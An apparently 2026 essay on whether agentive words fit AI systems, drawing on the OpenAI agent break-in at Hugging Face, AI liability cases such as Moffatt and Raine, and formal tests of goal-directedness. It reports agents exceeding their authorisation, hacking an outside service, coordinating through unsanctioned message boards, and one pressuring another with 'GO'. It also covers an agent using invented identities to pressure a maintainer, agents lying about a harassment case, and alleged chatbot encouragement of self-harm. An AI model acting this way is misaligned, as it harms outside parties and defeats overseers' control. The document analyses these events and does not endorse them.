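Seth called Patel's summary "dangerously misleading". He agreed that "the @OpenAI agents did unexpectedly bad things" and that the company needed much better testing, so he was objecting to the vocabulary, not the alarm. Earlier in August, he had argued that phrases like "going rogue" make AI harder to control. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, sided with Seth but granted that Patel's piece was well written and compelling. Sriram Krishnan, who told everyone to read Patel for the timeline, added that the agents had no more desires than a thread running on a processor.

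Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had made a more precise complaint the day before Patel's article appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had posted that the agents showed "self-sacrificing altruistic behavior" and were "suiciding" for the swarm. Kasirzadeh asked safety researchers to stop using such words to describe the shutdown of an agent.

The events behind those words were real but less dramatic. Some instances ran experiments that would help the others but were likely to ruin their own test results. Recruiters looked for instances that were near the end of their budget anyway. One was told in a message that there was "NO scoring value loss" because its result was already spoiled, so it gave up a score it probably couldn't have had. "Suicide" is the wrong word for a run that was about to end while hundreds of others continued. Wijk and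 colleagues' term, "self-risking experiments", meets Kasirzadeh's objection. It also keeps the surprising fact, which "agent shutdown" would lose, that instances set to pass a test risked their own results to help others pass.

The literary scholar Leif Weatherby extends the complaint to the researchers' technical vocabulary in *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human* (2026), a *New York Times* opinion piece. He asks why experts talk about computer programs "as if they had souls". He accepts some everyday cases. He says that his dog loves him, and he might call a chatbot "you". But he objects to "cheating" and "reward hacking", and to Anthropic researchers comparing their models to Edmund in *King Lear*, who is called base and decides to live up to it.

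However, the comparison with Edmund doesn't assume that the model has a soul. It amounts to a prediction that a model rewarded in training for cheating at one thing will behave worse elsewhere. Researchers can test that, as they did with the models trained on insecure code. Weatherby could fairly answer that most newspaper readers will remember the villain rather than the experiment.

### The replies

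Henry Shevlin, who, like Kasirzadeh, works at Google DeepMind, replied to such critics that there are "parallel dangers of *insufficient* anthropomorphism". He argued that people who think these systems are only tools will take them to be "far more inert, passive, and dumb than they really are". An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon wrote that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people for the future better than the alternative, even though the picture is partly wrong. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that the human terms are tempting but that the technology is a tool.

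Hurley cites these disagreements as evidence against the writer Jon Stokes's theory that the dispute divided Google's staff, who see AI as a fairly normal technology, from Anthropic's. Two colleagues on opposite sides show that the theory has exceptions, but Hurley's stronger conclusion, that nothing predicts which side a person will take, rests on a handful of posts.

OpenAI's handling of the first message board offers some support for Shevlin. In late May one of its teams saw an instance using the board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how much the instances were communicating. They fixed the security faults, and the tests resumed. Someone who thinks of a faulty tool would expect the repair to end the trouble, but another attempt followed within days, as one would expect from a determined person. OpenAI could also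 have predicted this from mechanistic evidence, since unauthorised messages had become more frequent over a training run, but it worked that out only afterwards.

*Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (Goedecke, 2026), a reply to Salvaggio, defends anthropomorphism mainly on the grounds that it helps with prediction. Goedecke says that someone who sees only a computer program needs a new theory for each piece of social behaviour, whereas "broadly human-like" covers them all. His examples include agents that cooperated for the good of the group and agents that argued or refused. By McCarthy's standard, an ascription has to rule something out, but "human-like" would have fitted either behaviour because people do both. The human comparison also suggests that at least one of 700 employees would have told a manager, but OpenAI reports that it learned of the intrusion from its security monitoring.

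A narrower ascription does much better. OpenAI first reported that the models had broken in to get the solutions to the test, but the August reports corrected this: most of the instances had already used a shortcut to get the answer their task asked for, and many carried on for days. They had read a published description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. The grader did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

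"They wanted the answers" predicts that the agents would stop once they had the answers. "They wanted a pass, and believed that the right answer wasn't enough" fits what they did. A version without the mental verbs would still rely on the intentional stance, as with GPT-4o's flattery. Here, that stance allowed investigators to replace a wrong explanation with a better one.

Goedecke also denies that describing the agents in human terms excuses OpenAI. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, he writes, nobody would need to prove that interns are mindless before blaming the company.

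### Three sentences rewritten

The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline, "OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue", could become "A hacking test that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards led to a break-in at Hugging Face". This restores the company's decisions to run the test and reduce the safeguards, and no longer attributes the word "rogue" to OpenAI. But a reader might now think that OpenAI's employees did the hacking. The Columbia Journalism Review column that passes on the Associated Press's advice against human verbs has the same problem when it refers to "OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face". A headline that mixes the two kinds of description is better: "OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, against instructions, in a test with reduced safeguards". "Broke into" is agentive, but it describes what happened to the systems and implies nothing about what the models felt.

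CBS News (2026) wrote that a model "went rogue and hacked the firm Hugging Face on its own". A rewrite might be: "About 700 runs of OpenAI's models, nearly all of them runs of one unreleased model, took part in a break-in at Hugging Face after OpenAI had set many of them tasks they couldn't solve." This makes clear that the number counts runs, and it restores the detail about impossible tasks. "On its own" is the part of the original worth keeping, provided it means only that no human directed the attack. It shouldn't suggest that the model chose its circumstances, since OpenAI chose the tasks, the safeguards, the number of runs and how long they could last.

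Patel's sentence about the three civilisations could be rewritten as "Between May and July, runs of OpenAI's models that were supposed to work separately left messages for one another, and after a repair cleared the messages, later runs started again." This loses the drama, along with the suggestions of a shared memory and a plot against the staff. It also loses Patel's correct impression of something organised. Adding "and used them to divide up work" after "one another" restores that impression.

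### "We should continue"

None of these rewrites accounts for a chain of thought that Salvaggio reproduces from the investigation. In it, an instance wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope", then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI quotes a similar passage in which an instance called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and continued.

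Reduced safeguards and impossible tasks would explain the break-in equally well if the instances had never registered that it was off limits. The difference matters for preventing another one. If the runs had lacked that information, clearer instructions might have been enough. These runs had it and used it to describe their own conduct correctly, but they continued anyway. A mechanistic sentence can describe this accurately: "The run produced text classifying the attack as out of scope, and then continued the attack." But neither that sentence nor "it knew and did it anyway" explains why classifying the attack as out of scope had so little effect on what the run did next.

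The instances gave reasons in their text, namely the impossible task and the peers. Wijk and colleagues accept something close to this. They write that agents realised the activity was out of scope and unethical but joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. That is a causal claim, and the evidence for it is mostly what the instances wrote. Such accounts can be wrong, as when Claude wrote that it had carried the 1 in an addition it had computed differently. One could test the claim by rerunning an instance without the peers' messages, but the investigators had no access to the internal model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use.

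OpenAI describes a case in which the peers do seem to have mattered. An instance wrote that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI presents this as an example of how one agent could manipulate another.

The investigation's agentive wording also needs care because some of it may come from a model's summaries. The records were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, do much of the reading. They warn that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose record it was summarising, and that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the activity was. The short quotations are therefore safer evidence than the summaries around them.

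One instance that found the board wrote "OH MY GOD!" Wijk and colleagues report that agents "expressed great excitement", which the text shows. Patel's "became giddy" attributes an internal state to the agents, and the work on Claude's emotion vectors found that the tone of the text is an unreliable guide to such states.

### Models as "plot extenders"

Archer and his co-author Nobel Suhendra argue that the instances went on because language models cannot step back and question a plan when it meets obstacles in the world. The models extend a plot "purely from within", and what looks like rebellion is, in their view, the limit of the models' generality. A chess engine cannot judge whether a game is worth winning either, and nobody suspects it of going rogue. A rogue AI is supposed to have general intelligence and yet carry out an instruction long after the results have become absurd. Archer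 and Suhendra consider this a contradiction, because they think the ability to question a plan is part of what makes intelligence general.

Much of the record fits the description of a system that continues whatever text is in front of it. Instances that read the board found a story already in progress, in which a group was attacking an outside company, and nearly all of them continued it. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." A system pursuing its assigned goal would have less reason to drift like that.

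The instance did notice the drift, however, and others noticed that the attack was unauthorised. Archer and Suhendra could reply that characters in stories have scruples too, but if every pause and objection counts as part of the plot, their description excludes nothing and is no better than "human-like". It would be more useful to claim that models voice doubts about a plan far more often than they abandon it, which the records could support or refute.

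The contradiction also depends partly on how general intelligence is defined. Many clever people pursue a target at work without asking whether it makes sense, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence. Archer and Suhendra grant that the models still pose risks.

### Real targets

The text that OpenAI quotes from the Hugging Face attack is evidence against the idea that models in such tests take everything for a simulation, which would make their conduct much less worrying. The instance that paused wrote of "real" harm, and the one that called the attack arguably unauthorised also described its target as an unrelated "external service". A run that treated Hugging Face as simulated would have been unlikely to produce either phrase.

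An incident at the UK AI Security Institute raises the same question. Ahmed says that in one of the institute's tests, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos model tried to get harmful code into a real software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The institute called this the first time it had seen risks around autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly" in the real world. The project was real, but the institute's description leaves open whether the model took the maintainer to be real.

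Researchers could test this by running such a scenario many times in isolation and telling the model, in a random half of the runs, that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. If a belief that nobody real was involved explained the attacks, they should be rarer in that half. This would improve on the blackmail test, where nobody assigned the statements at random. However, a model might discount the assurance, since people who design fictional tests can also write one.

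## "The chatbot is responsible for its own actions": wording, blame and the law

Whether OpenAI's models believed Hugging Face was a real company matters for predicting what such models will do next, but it matters much less to a court deciding who pays for the damage. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), one of the best-known decisions about a chatbot's words, does not address what the chatbot believed or wanted.

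Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the reply, someone who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about 1,640 Canadian dollars, applied within a week, and got no refund. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", and the airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

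The tribunal wrote the words about the chatbot being responsible for its own actions, although people often attribute them to Air Canada. According to the tribunal, the airline argued that it couldn't be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", and didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". His paraphrase is harsher than the argument itself, which also covers human staff and so would have been just as bad a defence if a clerk had given Moffatt the wrong answer.

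Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its representation was untrue or misleading, that it had made the representation negligently, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that this had caused a loss. Rivers found all five. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to know that one part of its website was more reliable than another. He ordered it to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. (Two slips of $10 in his sums both went against Moffatt.)

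None of those five conditions refers to the state of mind of whatever produced the words, so Rivers could use agentive language freely. He wrote that the chatbot "suggested" Moffatt could apply later and that Moffatt relied on its "advice", but also that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". These statements are compatible because "suggested" identifies where the information came from and "a part of Air Canada's website" identifies whose information it was. A rewrite such as "Air Canada's website displayed a false statement about refunds" would have led to the same order.

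Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, presents the decision as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision may not go even that far, because the chatbot may well have been pre-programmed too. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The decision is also a weak test of the airline's argument, since an employee represented the airline and never produced the contract terms it relied on. Nor do a small-claims tribunal's decisions bind other courts.

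### Employees and dogs

"Responsible" has at least three meanings here, and the sentence in the tribunal's gloss shifts between them. The chatbot was causally responsible for Moffatt's mistake, as a storm is responsible for a late train. Legal responsibility is about who must answer to a court, and moral responsibility is about who deserves blame. Air Canada was legally responsible, and Rivers didn't need to decide whether anyone at the company deserved blame for anything beyond the lack of care.

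The law often separates these meanings when whoever acted certainly has a mind. If a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a pedestrian while at work, the driver caused the injury and deserves the blame, but the employer generally has to pay as well, even if it hired and trained the driver with care. In California, a dog's owner is generally liable when it bites someone in public, even if it has never bitten anyone before. People can say that the dog bit someone, and presumably wanted to, without concluding that the owner isn't liable, and they don't need to write "a bite occurred" to hold the owner liable.

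Making a chatbot sound like a person would therefore help a company escape liability only if that person seemed to work for somebody else. An argument based on one part of employment law has some promise, because employers are often not liable for what employees do for their own purposes, well outside the job. If a court treated an AI agent as an employee, a company might argue that an agent that "went rogue" had acted outside its job in this way.

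### California's AB 316

California has barred that argument for AI systems. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The section defines artificial intelligence as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs for some objective, and that varies in its level of autonomy. The definition therefore allows for AI systems that act autonomously. Lawmakers could thus stop defendants from using machine agency as an excuse without settling the dispute about whether it exists. The bill's sponsor in the legislature, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, used an agentive verb herself when she welcomed the law, saying in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability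 for AI harm* (2025) that AI "has coaxed children into self-harm".

Defendants keep every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or entities. The ban also doesn't make anyone liable by itself. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill sets out the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care. A plaintiff relying on that rule still has to prove the lack of care.

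Suppose an AI agent that handles a shop's refunds sends a customer's money to a stranger, and the customer sues. Under AB 316, the shop can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own. But it can argue that the bank misdirected the payment, that the customer had entered the wrong account number, or that no careful shop could have foreseen such an error. The prohibition therefore seems narrow, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". The argument that the error was unforeseeable is different from the barred one, but may rest on much the same facts. An engineer's testimony about a surprising output, for example, could support either. How much AB 316 changes will depend on how strictly judges distinguish the two defences.

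The choice of description could also affect a verdict through its bearing on foreseeability. But a developer that knew its model had cheated on earlier tests would struggle to call later cheating unforeseeable, whether its staff had described the model as "a cheat" or recorded a rising rate of unauthorised messages.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have tried the defence that AB 316 bars. OpenAI reportedly gave a different defence in the best-known suit over a death involving a chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), it was the first suit of its kind against the company.

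The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed in October 2025, uses agentive verbs throughout, but it also makes detailed claims about what OpenAI did. The table pairs some of the verbs with the design claims that would best explain them. All of these are allegations.

| What ChatGPT did, in the complaint's words | What OpenAI did, according to the complaint |
|---|---|
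| "actively worked to displace" his ties with his family | Gave GPT-4o human-like expressions of empathy, and a memory for personal details that was on by default |
| kept "validating his plans" | Engineered it to flatter users and agree with them |
| "recognized a medical emergency but continued to engage" | Replaced a rule to refuse the subject, in May 2024, with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation" |
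| "coached" him | Took self-harm off the list of disallowed content in February 2025, and didn't end such conversations automatically, as it did with requests for copyrighted text |

The right-hand column describes training and deployment mechanistically, and most of the legal claims depend on that description. Under the California law described in the complaint, a product has a defective design if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Neither test requires the product to have intended anything. Plaintiffs in the United States also have reason to emphasise design because Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from many claims over content that other people supply. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a guide for defendants, explains that plaintiffs now argue that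 human-like design, persistent memory and features meant to prolong use fall outside that protection.

One of the family's claims depends more heavily on its verbs. Their lawyers cite a California criminal law against anyone who "deliberately aids, advises, or encourages" a suicide, and argue that any human being would face prosecution for what GPT-4o did. GPT-4o isn't a person in law, so OpenAI would have to be the one that acted deliberately, and designing a product that keeps talking is very different from deliberately encouraging one boy. The lawyers make up for this with agentive language, at one point describing GPT-4o as "knowing" a fact that made its advice more dangerous. Elsewhere in the complaint, they fault OpenAI for letting teenagers believe that such replies showed understanding, when the replies were "algorithmically generated without genuine understanding".

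A lawyer can plead both claims, and both are true on one reading. The model had the information in Dennett's sense, because the information could affect the output, but it lacked a human understanding of what was at stake. The complaint doesn't make that distinction, and a defendant could quote either passage against the other.

The complaint's evidence about design varies in strength. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and nothing ended the conversations. If the figures are right, they are directly relevant to what the company could have known. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI wrote that about the update of 24 and 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam died. The admission therefore isn't evidence about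 the version he used, though earlier versions may have flattered users too.

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its statement that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and reports its argument that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company also pointed to suicidal thoughts he had described having for years before he used ChatGPT. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, and replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

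These arguments concern causation and another person's fault, and AB 316 expressly allows both. (Whether the new law applies to a suit over a death in April 2025 is a separate question.) OpenAI does not use them to clear itself by blaming the chatbot. In Bloomberg Law's account, the company's defence describes ChatGPT as acting only when it credits ChatGPT with directing a boy towards help.

"Coached" and "directed him to seek help" could each be true of different messages. It would be strange for a human coach to send someone to a helpline 100 times, or for a counsellor to then help with the plan. A mechanistic account makes this mixture less puzzling. The complaint quotes OpenAI's explanation, published on the day the family sued, that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. The family's lawyers call this a distraction from the decision to drop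 the refusal rule, and say that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. Both explanations could be true, and the full record of the conversations should show how far each one holds.

A news report could say, "Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT answered successive stages of his planning with help and encouragement, after OpenAI had replaced a rule to refuse the subject with an instruction to keep the conversation going." Like "coached", this wording conveys that the replies followed his situation over time, which "generated harmful content" would lose. It drops the suggestion in "coached" that ChatGPT was working towards his death, for which the complaint offers no separate evidence.

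In the rulings reported so far, no court has weighed that allegation. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among the cases, which are jointly titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the court will handle them together because they raise common questions of law and fact. In April a federal judge refused to pause a related case, about a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). These decisions settle where and when courts will hear the claims. The closest to a ruling on substance came in an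 earlier suit against Character.AI, in which the judge let most of a family's claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output.

The proceeding was still growing in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new private suits that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to be added to the proceeding, and separate suits by the attorneys general of eight states.

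### Experiments on wording and blame

Judges have rules for assigning liability, but jurors, readers and voters may be more influenced by a verb. The classic evidence is *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability* (2010), by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky. In their first study, 236 students read about a restaurant fire that began when a diner's napkin touched a candle. Half read an agentive version, in which she "had ignited the napkin", and half read a version of the same events in which "the napkin had ignited". Readers of the agentive version blamed her more and thought she should pay about $935 towards the damage, while the other readers said about $689.

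A later study used an event that many of the 589 participants already knew about, Justin Timberlake exposing Janet Jackson's breast at the 2004 Super Bowl. People who read that he "tore" part of her costume set his fine about 53% higher than people who read that it "tore". The wording affected even people who had watched the video.

This is good evidence that grammar affects blame, but both sentences were about a human being, and there was no one else to blame. It applies most directly to rewrites that name nobody. By analogy, "The output contained encouragement of self-harm" should attract less blame than "ChatGPT encouraged self-harm", but it isn't obvious that any of the blame taken off ChatGPT would shift to OpenAI. The study supports writing "OpenAI released a model that encouraged self-harm" much better than it supports leaving out who acted.

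Two later experiments tested the effect of wording about AI. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues drew on the case of a portrait made with an algorithm, which Christie's had sold for $432,500. They described an invented artwork to participants and presented the AI either as a tool that an artist used or as an agent that created the work. Participants who read the agentive version gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had developed the system, and less to the artist.

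So blaming the AI more did mean blaming one human less, but that human was the user. This is roughly the opposite of what critics of agentive language would predict for a company like OpenAI, which is in the technologist's position. Their prediction fits better for a company like Air Canada, which uses a system. But people may divide credit for a picture differently from blame for a harm such as a death or a lost refund.

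In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), Petersen and Almor had participants read about "Dr. AI", a system that had given dangerous health advice. The text presented the system as either an agent or an instrument, and participants then rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were. People with little experience of AI held the system more responsible when the text presented it as an agent (z = 2.13, p = 0.032), but people with more experience did not.

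That result is modest, comes from one subgroup, and has a p-value not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. It also concerns only the AI's rating. Participants rated each party separately, so a higher rating for the AI doesn't by itself mean a lower one for the company. On separate seven-point scales, the AI could go from 2 to 4 while the company stayed at 6. If people instead had 100 points of blame to divide, raising the AI's share from 10 to 25 would lower the humans' share from 90 to 75. Critics who warn that blaming the machine reduces blame for its makers are assuming that people divide a fixed amount of blame, which this result doesn't establish.

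### Whom the wording shields

A court may divide fault in percentages, so a larger share for one party can mean a smaller share for another. But the shares go to people and organisations. A chatbot has no money and can't be a defendant, so it can't take a share from its maker. The user can, as in OpenAI's argument that Adam breached its terms.

Describing a chatbot as a tool, rather than an agent, makes it easier to shift blame to the user. If ChatGPT is only a tool that responds to prompts, it is natural to ask what the user was doing with it. Elon Musk used mechanistic language in the same way when he wrote that Grok generated images only at users' request. In Epstein's experiment, the artist received more of the responsibility when the AI was described as a tool. A company that wants to avoid blame can therefore use either the agentive or the mechanistic description, and the mechanistic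 one has the advantage of sounding sober.

The people bringing the claims now favour agentive language. Krell used it to promote AB 316, and Edelson's firm used it on nearly every page. Bernard and Hendrix report that eight states warn of "rogue" agents in their suits and cite the Hugging Face break-in, and that Iowa makes OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate ground for its suit. Here "rogue" is part of the accusation that the company built something it couldn't control and told the public it was safe, so the word does little to excuse the company.

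The critics have a better case about headlines. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a suit against OpenAI and its affiliates over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The defendants argue that the company couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Nobody had asked a court to hold ChatGPT liable, so a correct headline would be "OpenAI says it is not liable for Florida State shooting". The phrase "ChatGPT Not to Blame" in a Bloomberg Law headline has a similar fault, although the filing in that case did deny that ChatGPT had caused the death. Both headlines start with "OpenAI", but they present a dispute about the company's conduct as one about the character of its product.

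Moral blame is harder to assign than damages. A court can order a company to pay without finding out who decided to drop a safeguard, what that person knew, or who objected. We can't learn any of this from "ChatGPT coached him", and we learn little more from "OpenAI's design choices caused his death", because it refers to a few thousand employees as if they were one person. The Raine complaint more specifically alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for safety tests, a claim that a witness could confirm or deny.

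A description can also make the company the speaker. Tech Justice Law (2026), announcing some of the October suits, quotes the complaint that "OpenAI is allowed to talk to children". No employee talked to any child, and a reporter who wrote that sentence as fact would repeat the mistake of those who attributed Grok's apology to xAI. But as a statement of who should answer for the words, the sentence is close to the reasoning in Moffatt, where the tribunal treated the false statement on the screen as Air Canada's own representation.

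## Tests for when talk of goals and beliefs is justified

A court can hold a company to its chatbot's words without deciding whether the chatbot wanted anything. But someone who has to predict what the system will do next, or choose between "it was trying to pass the test" and "it produced the kind of text that training had rewarded", needs a way to tell when talk of goals is justified. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, most of which start from Dennett's view that we may treat a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict it.

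### Patterns and forecasts

One objection to this view is that it makes beliefs depend on the observer. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replied that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every detail. He used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. One can work out the state of every cell at every step, but some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they travel across the grid. Anyone who recognises a glider can predict where it will be much later with far less work, though the prediction may be wrong if the glider hits something. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires were real in the same way, because they let people predict one another without keeping track of neurons.

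This standard is hard for a sentence about one event to meet. There is almost nothing to compress in a single false reply about a refund, so "the chatbot lied" is useful only if it helps us predict the chatbot's behavior in other cases.

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) defend their agentive wording on these grounds. They simulated a company in which AI agents assigned staff to tasks over Slack, a workplace chat program. Two of the agents received private messages saying that their employees, Alice and Carol, refused to work with a colleague, Bob, because he had harassed them, and wanted this kept quiet. One of the two women had to work with him, and another agent kept asking for reasons. Of 140 agents running on models with downloadable parameters, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob, and 107 of those gave a false or misleading reason.

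According to Taraz and his co-authors, inferring a goal from the first half of a run usually lets one predict the second half far better. They make no claim about human-like mental states. This is a reasonable defence of talking about goals, but its strength depends on how well one could predict the same behaviour without them. If an agent has claimed the task without Bob five times, one could also predict a sixth by assuming only that it repeats its claim.

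One of their variations is more useful for telling a goal from a habit. A colleague had sent Alice a meeting request that clashed with her first meeting with Bob, so her agent could use it as an excuse. In a control version, where Alice had no objection to Bob, agents treated the request as optional and never cited it. So if an agent cites the request when Alice wants to avoid Bob, "it was looking for an excuse" explains this better than "it honours meeting requests".

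### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal, with the assumption that it usually takes one of the best available steps towards that goal. If both kinds of description start with equal odds,

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged over all the goals under consideration, gave to the behaviour, and D is the same figure for the device descriptions.

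In their informal examples, a thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is colder than the setting" is about as short as "keep the room near the setting". The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive, but describing it as a device takes an enormous list of numbers. Describing it as an agent takes six words, "it wants to win at Go". By this test, "it is only a mathematical function" doesn't count against describing a language model as an agent.

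In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device's next step could depend only on its last move and what was in front of it, while an agent could be heading for any of the balloons. The odds below follow from the published results.

| Path of the triangle | Better description | How many times more probable it made the path |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million |
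| Straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | Agent | About 98,000 |
| 100 random steps | Device | About 12 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | Agent, if goals may change | About 700 trillion |
| The same path | Device, if goals may not change | About a trillion |

The last two rows show a risk in studying chatbots, whose apparent goals often change with the prompt. An investigator who assumes one fixed goal may conclude that there is none, but allowing a new goal at every reply makes it possible to explain any behaviour. Orseau and his co-authors allowed the goal to change, but with a probability of only 1/(t + 1) at step t.

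### Whether the system would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to this method. First, when a system has only two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten. Second, the method relies only on what the system actually did, so someone using it can mistake an accident for a purpose. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops water as well as any device made for the job.

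They define an agent instead as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The rock isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Their example of an agent is a mouse on the middle square of three. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right, but the ground is icy, and the mouse slides the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, and if it heads left, 30%. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slides the wrong way three quarters of the time, heading left becomes the 70% option. A mouse that learns about the ice and starts heading left is an agent by this definition.

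A thermostat fails the test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that for most systems trained by reward, the training process is an agent but the finished system, whose parameters no longer change, is not. On this view, OpenAI's training of GPT-4o is the best candidate for something that sought users' approval in April 2025, because it would have produced a blunter model if users had preferred bluntness.

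Chatbots are a less clear case than thermostats. Their parameters are also fixed, but a prompt can state that an action now has a different effect, and the output may change accordingly. How many chatbots pass the test depends largely on whether this counts as adapting.

### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score. An investigator picks a possible goal and works out how a system would behave if it pursued that goal with a given level of competence and was otherwise as random as possible. The investigator then chooses the level of competence that best predicts the real behaviour, and compares the prediction with a blind guess:

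score = average of [log p(action) − log(1/n)]

Here p(action) is the probability that the best prediction assigned to the system's actual action, and n is the number of actions it could have taken. A mouse that heads for visible cheese 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. (The paper gives 0.19 out of 0.69 because it uses natural logarithms.) A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system measured against an outcome it can't affect. Goals that are easy to satisfy score low because many kinds of behaviour would satisfy them by accident.

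The score depends heavily on which goal one tests. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score if the supposed goal is to produce exactly those outputs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model against its own text would not be very insightful. "The chatbot wanted to say that" is uninformative for the same reason. A claim about a chatbot's goal needs to be about something beyond the words, such as whether the customer goes away or a file survives.

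The score is also limited to the circumstances in which someone measured it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing those circumstances, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

### Moving the reward

Suppose a system chooses between two buttons, A and B, and a reward always follows A. The system picks A in 90% of trials. "It seeks the reward" and "it outputs A", each with an allowance for 10% of errors, both give A a probability of 90%. We can measure how badly a description predicts by its average cost in bits, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to whatever happened. Guessing by coin toss costs 1 bit per trial, and each of these descriptions costs

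−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47

A million more trials wouldn't separate them. But if the experimenter moves the reward to B and lets the system find out, the goal description now gives B a probability of 90%, and the habit description still gives it 10%. If the system goes on picking A 90% of the time, the goal description costs

−0.9 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 3.0

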